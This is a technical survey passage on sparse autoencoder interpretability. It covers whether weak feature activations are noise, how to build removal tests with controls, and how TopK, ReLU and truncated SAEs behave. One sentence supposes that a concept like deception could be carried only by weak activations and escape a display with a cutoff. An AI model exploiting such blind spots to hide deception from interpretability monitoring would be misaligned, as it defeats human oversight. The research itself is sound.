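Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature's meaning changes with activation strength. In this version, all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile. If the feature meant the same thing at every strength, the evaluator could do no better than chance. With four texts from the top decile and one from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one 51% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it identified the strong text only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance.

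If a feature's strength measured the degree of one property, finding one weak text among four strong ones should be about as hard as finding one strong text among four weak ones. The first is easier, plausibly because strong examples resemble each other while weak ones vary, so one of the four weak texts usually looks stranger than the strong text. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features cannot both have a single meaning and be simply on or off.

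### What happens to interpretability without weak activations

If weak activations make features hard to explain, SAEs that suppress them should have features that are easier to explain. Gao and colleagues compared TopK and ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, using explanations made of n-grams (short sequences of tokens, with wildcards allowed). For each feature, they took up to 16 random texts that activate it and cut each one down to the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more. They then checked which tokens a wildcard could replace. Recall is the share of another 16 random activations that the patterns match. Precision is the share of the patterns' matches on which the feature fires.

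TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU SAEs with the same number of features and a similar L0. Their precision was slightly lower, at over 0.9 times that of the ReLU SAEs. Gao and colleagues conclude that TopK features have fewer spurious activations, because TopK in effect clamps small activations to zero.

This could be the whole explanation only if many activations were spurious. Removing activations that no pattern matches raises recall by half only if they made up a third of the total, which is possible for a ReLU SAE. But the two SAEs were trained separately and have different dictionaries, and the TopK features may also respond to simpler patterns. N-grams are also a crude test because they can't express a topic or a tone. Even with TopK, Gao and colleagues say, a large fraction of randomly sampled activations still mix meanings, especially in their GPT-4 SAE.

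Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, went further and removed activation strength entirely. They started from a feature in a transcoder, which works like an SAE but predicts the output of one of the language model's components from that component's input. The feature fires inside Python documentation strings in the top seven deciles of its range and on all sorts of non-code text in the bottom three. If the distribution is skewed, the top seven deciles can include quite weak activations, so this feature may be consistent over most of its range.

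They then trained binary transcoders, in which every feature is either 0 or 1. On SmolLM2 135M, the average binary feature was more interpretable, but the patched loss was higher. Weighting features by how often they fire eliminated the interpretability advantage and often reversed it. The binary transcoders had uninterpretable features that fire extremely often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, whereas no feature in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10%.

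Quirke and colleagues hypothesise that training moved the information from the low deciles into these frequent features. If they're right, the low deciles held something that helped the reconstruction, since training would not be expected to preserve pure noise. They did not test this directly. A binary feature also loses the exact strength of its strong activations, and the frequent features might be making up for that instead. The pattern may not be general. In a single training run on the larger SmolLM2 1.7B, the binary version remained more interpretable even after weighting by frequency.

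### Hard to interpret does not mean useless

Being unable to explain weak activations doesn't show that they are noise, because an activation can be useful without being interpretable. A feature that fires at 0.1 to cancel some leftover error improves the reconstruction, even though it has no meaning that a reader could find in the text. A weak activation can also match its feature's label exactly and make no difference to anything.

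One proposal is to treat a feature as active only when it reaches about half of its maximum activation. A person looking at a token would then see, for example, that the model is strongly representing the Golden Gate Bridge, without dozens of weak and confusing features listed as well. This seems reasonable for display, but it's unclear how many tokens have any feature firing that strongly.

The objection to hiding weak activations in a feature's display is that later layers of the language model may use them. Suppose a feature responds mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge and slightly to positive sentiment. Its strong activations are all on text about the bridge, so its weak activations on cheerful text about other things look like noise to anyone who knows the feature by its top examples. Several such features together could still represent the sentiment, and later layers could read it from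 the activation vector. More worryingly, a concept like deception might be represented only by a combination of weak activations, without making any single feature fire strongly. A display with a cutoff at half the maximum would then miss it completely.

There is a little evidence against this for one feature. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on errors in code and set it to minus five times its maximum while the model read a short program with a bug. The model then predicted the output that the program would have given without the bug. If other computations relied heavily on this feature, one might expect the intervention to garble the output. But the intervention was large and the prompt was about exactly what the feature represents, so we learn a lot about the feature's main role and very little about its weak activations on unrelated text.

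Evidence about whole features supports the objection's general point that poor explanations don't imply small effects. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. In their tests, features whose firing was poorly explained tended to have slightly more explainable effects on the output.

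Quirke and colleagues ranked all the features of a binary transcoder by interpretability, divided them into groups that fire about equally often in total, set one group at a time to zero, and measured the effect on loss. Removing the two most interpretable groups raised the loss the most. Among the other groups, deleting features that nobody could explain raised the loss about as much as deleting fairly clear ones. Every active feature in that transcoder has a value of 1, so the experiment separates interpretability from activation strength but can't show how much a weak activation matters in an ordinary SAE.

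## How is a removal test built, and what can it show?

A removal test takes some activations away from a trained SAE and changes nothing else:

1. Freeze the encoder and decoder.
2. Choose a rule for which activations to remove, and a cutoff for that rule.
3. Run the language model on ordinary text up to the SAE's layer, and encode each activation vector as usual.
4. Set the chosen activations to zero, leave the others exactly as they were, and decode.
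5. Record the remaining L0 and the MSE.
6. Put the new reconstruction into the language model, run the remaining layers, and record the patched loss.
7. Repeat with other cutoffs, and plot the MSE and the patched loss against L0.

The curve should start at a cutoff that removes nothing, because each result is compared with the intact SAE. L0 goes on the horizontal axis because different removal rules have cutoffs in different units, and they can be meaningfully compared only when they leave the same number of active features.

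The choice of evaluation text also matters. The first graphs in *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, a 2024 blog post that reports this kind of test on Pythia-70M, showed patched losses of 5.0 or more, which a reader found suspiciously high. The model predicted badly on passages that start in the middle of a document, and the evaluation text came from a different dataset than the SAE's training text. The post's author then redid most of the graphs. A high baseline doesn't invalidate a comparison made on identical tokens, but removing features may increase the loss less when the model already predicts badly.

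### Choosing what to remove

The same post defines four rules for removing single activations:

- **Weakest per token:** remove the $k$ smallest activations on each token.
- **Share of maximum:** remove an activation if it is below, say, 10% of the largest value its feature ever reaches.
- **Quantile:** remove the lowest 10% of each feature's activations.
- **Global threshold:** remove every activation below one fixed value, such as 0.1.

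The middle two rules exist because some features have average activations ten times as large as others, so 0.5 can be weak for one feature and strong for another. To see how much the choice matters, take a made-up token with four active features:

| Feature | Activation on this token | Largest activation anywhere | 10th percentile of its activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.8 | 12 | 0.9 |
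| R | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| S | 0.05 | 4 | 0.02 |

Removing the single weakest activation or applying a global threshold of 0.1 deletes S. The 10%-of-maximum rule deletes both S and Q. The quantile rule deletes only Q, although Q contributes sixteen times as much as S to this token (if all decoder vectors have length 1). Rules that use each feature's own range are better for testing whether a feature's low range means anything, while rules with one absolute scale are better for testing whether small contributions matter to the reconstruction.

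The per-feature rules also need enough data on each feature. The post calculated its feature statistics from 100,000 tokens, so a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would have about one activation, and its maximum and 10th percentile would be the same number. The weakest-per-token rule affects tokens unevenly, since removing five activations takes half the active features from a token with ten but only 5% from a token with a hundred. Gao and colleagues instead keep a fixed number per token, but this removes nothing from tokens that have few active features.

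To compare keeping a fixed number of features per token with using a threshold, one needs a threshold that gives roughly the same L0. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes a simple way to find one. Its SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of text, averaging 32 per token. For evaluation, it finds the smallest activation kept in each of several held-out batches and averages these values to get a fixed threshold. A prompt's active features then don't depend on the other prompts in its batch. Switching to the fixed threshold changed the MSE by less than 1% in the SAEs for the paper's standard model.

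Deleting whole features requires a different kind of rule, based on a property of the feature across all text or on its weights. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* deletes a feature from its GPT-2 SAEs if any one of three conditions holds:

- its decoder vector is shorter than 0.99
- its largest activation is below 1
- it fires on fewer than one token in a million

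The first condition depends on how the SAEs were trained. Training capped the length of each decoder vector at 1 instead of fixing it there. Since a longer decoder vector lowers the L1 penalty, a useful feature's vector should grow to the cap. The paper therefore treats a shorter vector as a sign that the feature isn't useful. But a full-length vector doesn't show that a feature is useful. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) suggests in a footnote that, without weight decay (a training term that shrinks weights), training does little to shorten an unproductive feature's vector.

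A removal test should apply the three conditions one at a time, although combining them makes sense for cleaning up a dictionary. If they are combined, a rise in loss could come from rare, strong features or from common, weak ones. The frequency condition also needs a lot of text. A feature that fires on one token in a million has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of a million tokens, and would then look dead.

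### A threshold is not a lower bias

It's tempting to implement a global threshold by lowering every encoder bias by the same amount. But this also reduces the surviving activations, which is the trade-off that JumpReLU avoids. The blog post first described the two methods as equivalent, until a reader pointed out the difference:

| Recorded activation | With a threshold of 0.1 | With the bias lowered by 0.1 |
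|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Both versions leave the same features active, so they have the same L0. But lowering the bias also shrinks the strong activations, so a test that did this would count the resulting damage as an effect of removing the weak ones.

This distinction is older than language-model SAEs. In *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (2014), Konda, Memisevic and Krueger argue that an autoencoder should separate selection, which determines whether a unit is active, from encoding, which sets its value. Selection may use a negative bias to keep most units off, but an active unit's value should be proportional to its match with the input, with no constant subtracted.

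### What removal does to the squared error

Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the residual, the part of the activation vector that the intact SAE fails to reconstruct. Let $v = \sum_{i \in R} f_i\, d_i$ be the total contribution of the removed set $R$. Removal turns the reconstruction into $\hat{x} - v$ and the residual into $r + v$, so the squared error changes by

$$\|r + v\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + 2\,r \cdot v$$

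This extends the earlier formula from deleting one activation to deleting any number of them. If the removed part pointed towards the remaining error, the second term is positive and the removal does extra harm.

The L1 penalty makes this extra harm predictable. Suppose every decoder vector has length 1 and the activations exactly minimise the L1 objective for a fixed dictionary. Then, for each active feature, a small change in $f_i$ cannot improve the objective, so its derivative must be zero:

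$$-2\,d_i \cdot r + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_i \cdot r = \lambda/2$$

Every active feature therefore has the same overlap with the residual, however strongly it fires. Substituting this into the second term gives

$$2\,r \cdot v = 2\sum_{i \in R} f_i\,(d_i \cdot r) = \lambda \sum_{i \in R} f_i$$

The cost of removal is thus $\|v\|^2$ plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the removed activations. For a single activation with $\lambda = 0.4$:

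| Recorded activation | Its square | $\lambda$ times the activation | Rise in squared error | Rise divided by square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.0084 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 2 | 27 | 1.08 |

Removing an activation recorded as 0.1 increases the squared reconstruction error by five times the activation's square. So the squared length of a contribution predicts the increase in error fairly well for strong activations but very poorly for weak ones.

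Removal also eliminates the penalty on the deleted activations, which exactly cancels the second term, so the training objective rises by only $\|v\|^2$. Removing an activation can therefore barely raise the training objective but raise the reconstruction error by several times as much.

When many activations are removed at once, overlaps between their features also matter. Fifty activations of 0.1 with perpendicular decoder vectors have $\|v\|^2 = 0.5$ and a sum of 5, so removing them raises the reconstruction error by $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$. If each pair of decoder vectors has a cosine of 0.05, $\|v\|^2$ grows by $50 \times 49 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 1.2$, and the increase in error is about 3.7. Small overlaps can add up because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of activations removed.

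A trained encoder meets the zero-derivative condition only approximately because of the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that this gap is unavoidable for an encoder of the usual form under the standard conditions for recovering sparse codes. Any removal test is therefore worth running with $\|v\|^2$ and $2\,r \cdot v$ computed separately. If the second term is close to $\lambda$ times the removed sum, the weak activations behave like larger components that have been shrunk. If the second term is negative, many of them are probably false activations. Deleting one activation $f$ lowers the squared error whenever its overlap with the residual is below $-f/2$.

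The formula also changes with the type of SAE. TopK training has no L1 penalty, so if the recorded activations minimize the reconstruction error for the chosen features, each active feature has zero overlap with the residual. Removing an activation of 0.1 then raises the error by only 0.01. Removing an activation of the same size from an L1-trained SAE can raise the error five times as much, so it is risky to apply results from one type to the other.

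### From reconstruction error to predictions

The patched loss follows a different formula. Let $g$ be the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation vector, taken at the intact reconstruction. For a small removed part,

$$\text{change in patched loss} \approx -g \cdot v$$

The squared error depends on the length of $v$ and how it lines up with the residual. The loss depends on how $v$ lines up with the directions the model's prediction is sensitive to, so if $v$ is perpendicular to $g$, removing it can raise the MSE and barely change the loss.

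*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a 2026 research log, makes this argument about reconstruction errors in general and gives an example where the two measures disagree. Its TopK SAEs, which kept 8 features per token, explained 81% of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-70M and 96% in the larger Pythia-410M. But patching in the reconstruction raised the loss by 66% in the smaller model and by about 77% in the larger one. The confidence intervals for the loss overlap, and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. With 100 million tokens and 32 features per token, the larger model's SAE preserved the loss better. The log is therefore weak evidence about model size, but it illustrates why a removal test needs both measurements.

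Gradients can predict the effects of removing single features fairly well. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared gradient predictions with actual removals for four model-SAE pairs. When removing a feature changed the log-probability of the answer, the prediction had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases.

The gradient and the removed part must be multiplied on each prompt before averaging, because averaging them separately can give the wrong effect. Suppose a feature fires at 5 on 1% of prompts, and the output's gradient along its direction is 0.2 on those prompts and zero elsewhere. The average effect is $0.01 \times 5 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. Multiplying the average activation, 0.05, by the average gradient, 0.002, gives 0.0001, a hundred times too small. Guo and colleagues call the difference between the two results the edit-gradient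 covariance and give the removal of a rarely firing feature as the typical case.

The two measurements can combine in several ways:

| MSE | Patched loss | Likely meaning | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | The activations reconstructed noise, or at least variation that later layers ignore | Harm on a few tokens, hidden by the average |
| Up | Up | The activations carried content that the model uses | Any removal of this size would do the same harm |
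| Up | Down | The activations hurt the model's predictions | The removal happened to offset another error of the SAE |
| Down | Flat or down | Many of the activations were false | The cutoff was tuned on the test text |
| Flat | Flat | The activations were negligible | Too little was removed to measure |

The first two rows are the main hypotheses in the 2024 blog post. Modeling noise in the activation vector can reduce an SAE's MSE, even though using that noise would not help the language model's predictions. If weak activations mostly model this noise, deleting them should raise the MSE much more than it raises the language model's loss.

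Removing a feature can lower the loss because it can improve individual predictions. When Guo and colleagues give Gemma-2-9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model predicts "Turkish" next with probability 0.349. Removing one feature raises this to 0.403, while removing another, whose contribution vector is about four times as long, barely changes it. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

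To distinguish harmful activations from ones that merely interact with the SAE's errors, one can subtract $v$ from the model's own activation vector instead, as Bricken and colleagues do when they ablate a feature. *ESSI* (2026) uses the same kind of edit to remove visual concepts from an image-generating model. This edit keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result, and the squared distance from the original vector is exactly $\|v\|^2$. If removal lowers the loss in the patched model but raises it in this version, the removed activations were probably useful to the model, and removing them only compensated for an SAE error. Patching measures how good a sparser reconstruction would be, while subtraction measures the effect of the removed contributions in an otherwise normal model.

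None of these outcomes shows that the features are real concepts. In experiments on synthetic data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Weak activations also depend heavily on the encoder. Google DeepMind replaced an SAE's encoder with a slower search algorithm and compared the activations of one interpretable feature. The two methods agreed closely when the feature was strong, but their weak activations were barely correlated. The result of removing weak activations is therefore specific to the encoder tested, and another encoder with the same dictionary could give a different result.

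### Controls

If deleting weak activations raises the loss, the obvious question is whether deleting anything else of the same size would have raised it just as much. The natural control is to remove randomly chosen activations of equal total size, but "size" can mean two things. Take twenty perpendicular activations of 0.1, with $\lambda = 0.4$ and the zero-derivative condition holding:

| What is removed | Sum of activations | Sum of squares | Rise in squared error |
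|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty activations of 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| One activation of 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.8 |
| One activation of 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

Removing the weak activations looks less harmful if the control matches their sum, and more harmful if it matches their sum of squares. I think it's cleanest to choose a control that raises squared error by the same amount, then compare the patched loss. This tests whether the model depends on weak activations more or less than on other parts of the reconstruction that reduce MSE equally. Deleting whole activations rarely matches the error exactly, so the control may have to shrink some random activations instead.

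The random control should include only active features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. They have 425,984 features, of which only about 10,700 to 31,100 receive a nonzero attribution score on any one example. The paper draws its random control from features that received such a score on at least one training example. A draw from the full dictionary would mostly pick features whose removal does nothing, and almost any set of active features would look important by comparison. A test on a single token should draw only from features active on that token.

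A random vector is a worse control than random features. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Gurnee replaced activation vectors in GPT-2 small with either an SAE's reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original. He measured the effect by KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. In the main activation stream between layers, the SAE's errors had 2.2 to 4.5 times the effect of random ones. One reader suggested that a small random vector is nearly perpendicular to every direction that later layers use, so it has little effect on them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that in follow-up work the difference disappeared with another choice of random perturbation. Compared with a random vector, deleted activations could look important just because they lie along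 directions that the model uses.

A random control can also mislead if a few of its features have extreme effects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies features aligned with the activation vectors' first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. In GPT-2, deleting one of the 50 features ranked most important raised the loss by 0.0966 on average. With the aligned features excluded, the average for the new top 50 was 0.0130. The excluded features made up at most 4% of the live features in any model tested. Deleting a random set with several of these features will raise the loss much more than deleting one with none, so it's best to repeat the draw many times and report results with and without them.

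Refitting the surviving activations tests whether the removed ones carried information that nothing else could supply. Suppose two features have identical decoder vectors and each fires at 0.5 to rebuild a component of length 1. Deleting one raises the squared error from 0 to 0.25. If the other can then increase to 1, the error returns to zero, so the deleted activation contributed to the reconstruction but was replaceable. The result should be compared with an intact SAE whose activations have also been refitted, because refitting reduces the error even when nothing is missing. Refitting can also restore the MSE without restoring the patched loss, since it optimises only the MSE.

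Setting an activation to zero can also remove a constant that has little to do with the particular token. For example, a feature might fire on every token at either 0.28 or 0.32, equally often. If the rest of the reconstruction is perfect, deleting the feature adds about 0.09 per token to the squared error, while replacing it with its average, 0.30, adds only 0.0004. The feature mostly acts as part of the decoder bias, and its variation from token to token hardly matters. Guo and colleagues define this mean replacement as an edit of $(m_i - f_i)\,d_i$ for a unit-length decoder vector, where $m_i$ is a fixed reference value. For a threshold test, one can average the removed contributions over all tokens and add the result to the decoder bias, which doesn't increase L0. This correction makes almost no difference for a rare feature, because a feature that fires at 5 on one token in 100,000 has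 an average activation of 0.00005.

The last control is a separately trained SAE with the same L0 as the cut-down one. If it has a lower patched loss, the removal curve overstates how much worse a reconstruction has to be at that L0, because training can organise a dictionary around fewer active features. The comparison can't show which individual features account for the difference, since separately trained SAEs can learn different features. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, found that two TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, but from different random starting weights, shared only about 53% of their features. The comparison should therefore use whole curves, ideally with several training runs for each.

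### Why loss recovered makes removal look harmless

Loss recovered can greatly understate the damage that a removal does. The SAE in the earlier example recovers 98% of the loss, with an untouched loss of 3.0, a patched loss of 3.2 and a zeroed loss of 13. If removing weak activations raises the patched loss to 3.3, the loss added by the SAE grows by half, from 0.2 to 0.3, but loss recovered falls only to 97%.

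Zeroing the main activation stream destroys nearly everything the model has computed so far, so almost any reconstruction does much better than the zeroed baseline. This is how Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE can score so highly even though inserting it raises the model's loss to that of a model trained with far less compute. Suppose a model's loss is proportional to its training compute to the power of $-0.05$, the untouched loss is 2.0, and zeroing the layer raises it to 13. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of $2.0 \times 10^{0.05} \approx 2.24$. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.24 would still recover $1 - 0.24/11$, or about 98%, of the loss added by zeroing.

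The baseline also varies with the place where the SAE is attached. Google DeepMind notes that zeroing one MLP layer (one of the model's feed-forward blocks) usually does little harm in a deep model, and that the effect of zeroing a single such layer tends to shrink as models get deeper. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* reports both measures for many SAEs on GPT-2 small, and they can rank the SAEs in opposite orders:

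| Where the SAE is attached | Patched loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 10 | 3.2201 | 87.70% |
| Attention output, layer 0 | 3.2327 | 99.24% |
| Main stream before attention, layer 3 | 3.2867 | 98.95% |

The SAE with the lowest patched loss has by far the worst percentage, because zeroing that layer's attention output raises the loss relatively little. The research log on Pythia uses a similar-looking score without this baseline. It defines the score as 2 minus the ratio of patched to untouched loss, so its values aren't comparable with those above.

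The increase in patched loss, in the original units, is a better main result for a removal test. It should come with the untouched loss and the intact SAE's patched loss, so readers can compare the increase with the loss the SAE was already adding. Converting losses to equivalent training compute, as Gao and colleagues do, gives a better sense of scale but requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for comparable models.

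Patched loss also misses some changes, because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Gurnee points out that if the patched model gives that token the same probability as before but has a different most likely token, the loss doesn't change. KL divergence would detect this, but it would also count shifts among unlikely tokens that may not matter, so it makes more sense to report both than to choose one.

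## What happens when the weakest activations are removed?

*Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* tests all four of its removal rules on one small model, Pythia-70M-deduped, which was trained on text without duplicate documents. The SAE takes the layer 3 activation vector as input and has 2,048 features, four times the number of entries in that vector. It was trained on 400 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, with no special method for reviving dead features.

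The reason for removing weak activations was that they looked meaningless, both across one feature's activations and across the features active on one token. For example, one feature fires mostly on apostrophes, and switching it off makes the model worse at predicting "s". Its weaker activations include some similar text and then a huge number of unrelated tokens. When 20 features were active on a single token, the strongest five or so made sense, and the other 15 made less and less sense as they got weaker.

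### Halving the number of active features

The global threshold worked best. It halved L0 while raising the patched loss by only about 0.08, but the MSE rose as well. If the weak activations were pure noise, removing them would have affected only the MSE, so the post concludes that they matter about equally for the loss and the MSE. The same thing happened in SAEs trained with other L1 coefficients, which started from different values of L0.

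A rise of 0.08 in the loss is an 8% rise in perplexity. If we again assume that loss is proportional to training compute to the power of $-0.05$, a model whose loss goes from 3.5 to 3.58 predicts about as well as one trained with 36% less compute. This is a real but modest decline in performance, given that half the active features were removed.

The removed activations were probably not all tiny. A global threshold that halves L0 must equal the median activation, and the post gives a median of 0.28 for a few tokens from an L1-trained SAE. If those tokens are typical, the test deleted everything below roughly 0.28. Suppose ten deleted activations are spread evenly between 0 and 0.28, their decoder vectors are perpendicular, and $\lambda = 0.4$ (the value from the earlier example, not from the post). The activations sum to 1.4 and their squares to about 0.26. Under the zero-derivative condition,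 deleting them raises the squared error by $0.26 + 0.4 \times 1.4 = 0.82$. More than two thirds of the increase comes from the second term, which arises because the penalty had shrunk these activations below their best values.

The global threshold did better than the quantile rule, which suggests that an activation's absolute size is a better guide to its usefulness than its rank among the feature's other activations. If the low end of each feature's range were mostly noise, the quantile rule would mostly remove noise and should have done well. In the earlier four-feature example, the quantile rule deletes Q (0.8) and a threshold of 0.1 deletes S (0.05). With the same $\lambda$, deleting Q raises the squared error by 0.96 and deleting S raises it by 0.02.

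This ranking of the rules is the weakest part of the post's evidence. It comes from a different SAE than the other results, and its graph is the only one not redone on text from the Pile. The remaining experiments used only the global threshold, so they don't show whether the ranking holds for a second SAE.

### Were the removed activations noise?

The result is evidence against the weak activations being all noise, but they could still be a mixture of noise and content that the model uses. If four fifths of their contribution to the MSE were noise and one fifth were useful content, removing them would still raise both the MSE and the patched loss.

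The post has no random-removal control, which is needed to detect a mixture. The claim that weak activations matter "similarly" for both measures relies on comparing two curves with different units. Both curves would still go up even if the weak activations were much less useful to the model than an equally large part of the strong ones.

Noise in the activation vector would produce a tail much like the one in the post. If the noise were a random vector with 512 entries and there were 2,048 random feature directions, the best-matching direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the noise, so that feature could explain only about 2% of the noise's squared length. Fitting a substantial part of the noise would take dozens of features, each firing weakly and on no recognisable kind of text.

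Results from Gao and colleagues make a mixture plausible. Among SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs had a lower patched loss than SAEs with other activation functions at the same MSE. Some of what the other SAEs reconstruct must therefore matter less to the model's predictions. Weak activations that fit noise could explain this for ReLU SAEs, but so could shrinkage, which may hurt predictions more than its share of the MSE suggests.

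The other result is that their scaling laws for reconstruction error fit much better with an added term that doesn't fall as the dictionary grows. For GPT-4, the normalised MSE of a TopK SAE with $n$ features, $k$ of them active, is approximately

$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

With 131,072 features and $k = 128$, the first term is 0.16 and the second is 0.18. On this fit, slightly over half of the remaining error would persist even with an unlimited dictionary. Gao and colleagues say that such a term could come from unstructured noise in the activations or from a kind of structure that an SAE doesn't capture. If it is noise, it is noise that the SAE failed to model. The formula doesn't measure how much noise the weak activations fit.

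Results on the Pile were similar except at the lowest values of L0, so the high baseline loss in the Pythia test is less of a concern. A more serious limitation is that Pythia-70M and a dictionary of 2,048 features are both tiny by later standards. With so few features, many concepts have no feature of their own, and the SAE may have to represent them by combining weak activations of features that mean something else. An SAE with a larger dictionary might do this less.

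### Removing and restoring features in TopK and ReLU SAEs

Gao and colleagues ran a version of the test to find out whether SAEs learn a progressive code. A code is progressive if its first part gives a rough version of the whole and each later part improves it. Some image files work this way, showing a blurry picture before the file has fully loaded. If an SAE's code is progressive, adding a token's activations in order from strongest to weakest should bring the reconstruction closer to the original vector at each step.

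After training, Gao and colleagues replaced each SAE's activation function with TopK($k'$) and measured the MSE for many values of $k'$. Lowering $k'$ removes the weakest activations. In a TopK SAE, $k'$ can also go above the training value $k$, which restores activations the SAE normally discards.

A TopK SAE was progressive only up to about its training value, $k$. Each additional feature lowers the MSE until $k'$, the number of features kept at test time, is slightly above $k$. The MSE then gets substantially worse as $k'$ rises further. Gao and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting to $k$.

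This can happen because adding a reading lowers the squared error only if the feature's direction overlaps with the leftover error by more than half the reading. Suppose all the directions are perpendicular, and ten features just below the cutoff have readings of 0.3 and overlaps of 0.2. Adding them lowers the error by 0.03 each, or 0.3 in total. If a hundred features further down have readings of 0.2, mostly from interference, and overlaps of 0.02, adding them raises the error by 0.032 each, or 3.2 in total. Training with TopK never corrects this, because readings outside the top $k$ don't enter the reconstruction.

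Restoring these extra activations raises the patched loss less than it raises the MSE. This roughly fits the noise hypothesis, but only for activations the TopK SAE has already learned to discard. Using the activations just below the cutoff can help, and not only in language models. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained TopK autoencoders on small images of handwritten digits and toys. They got slightly better classification by using somewhat more than $k$ features at test time, choosing the exact number on validation data.

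ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty are progressive down to their last positive activation, so even the weakest activations lower the MSE on average, as the zero-derivative condition predicts. This is evidence against the view that the tail consists mostly of false activations, since removing false activations would lower the error. But the tail could still contain many false activations, because the result is an average. If 60 correct activations each lower the squared error by 0.05 and 40 false ones each raise it by 0.01, the tail lowers it by 2.6 in total.

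*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) repeated the progressive test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The TopK SAEs stopped improving just past the training value of $k$. The ReLU SAEs kept improving as more features were restored, but did worse than the TopK SAEs when only a few features were kept. CLIP is very different from a language model, so these curve shapes probably come from how the SAEs are trained rather than from anything about language.

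Gao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold in place of a fixed number of features per token. For ReLU SAEs, the two methods gave nearly the same MSE at the same L0. For TopK SAEs, they matched below the training L0, but the threshold did worse above it. A global threshold did beat removal by rank on each token in the Pythia post, but that post's rule removes a fixed number of activations per token, while TopK($k'$) keeps a fixed number and so removes nothing from tokens with $k'$ or fewer.

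### Cutting 128 features to 64 and 32

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, ran a larger test on Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google. They trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features on the output of layer 12, using a billion tokens of web text. Each type had separate versions for 32, 64 and 128 active features. After training, they varied L0 and measured the share of variance left unexplained.

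Reducing an SAE trained at 128 to 64 or 32 active features gave a worse reconstruction than training an SAE at the lower number from the start. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger model from Alibaba, Balagansky and colleagues ran the same comparison with broadly similar results. The exact size of the gap is clearest when only one or two features remain, where they compare a truncated TopK SAE with one trained by their own method, HierarchicalTopK, to reconstruct well at every number of features up to 128:

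| Features kept per token | Variance explained, TopK trained at 128 | Variance explained, HierarchicalTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 45.7% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 54.2% |

Part of the damage from truncation comes from strong features that were never trained to work without the weaker ones. In an ordinary TopK SAE, a strong feature's decoder vector can point slightly off target because weaker features on the same token correct it. Removing the weaker features leaves an error that a different set of strong features would not produce. A removal test counts all of the added error as the weak activations' contribution, although some of it arises only because the strong features were trained alongside them.

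Balagansky and colleagues also ranked the active features on each token by strength and measured the cosine similarity between the decoder vectors of neighbours in that ranking. In TopK SAEs, this similarity increases as the features get weaker. Small overlaps add up across many pairs, so removing weak features one at a time could badly underestimate their combined effect. Balagansky and colleagues compared only neighbours, though, so their results don't show how large the underestimate would be.

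To explain why truncation works badly, Balagansky and colleagues counted "almost dead" features, which fire on fewer than one token in 100,000. At 128 active features, the SAEs had similar numbers of them. Truncating to 64 and then 32 increased the count considerably more in the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs than in the HierarchicalTopK SAE.

Some of this increase would occur simply because fewer features are active per token. With 128 of 65,536 features active, the average feature fires on one token in 512. With 32 active, it fires on one in 2,048, a drop of three quarters. A feature that started at three tokens in 100,000 and dropped by the same proportion would become almost dead, even if it were not unusually weak. Features that rarely rank near the top on any token lose more than three quarters of their activations.

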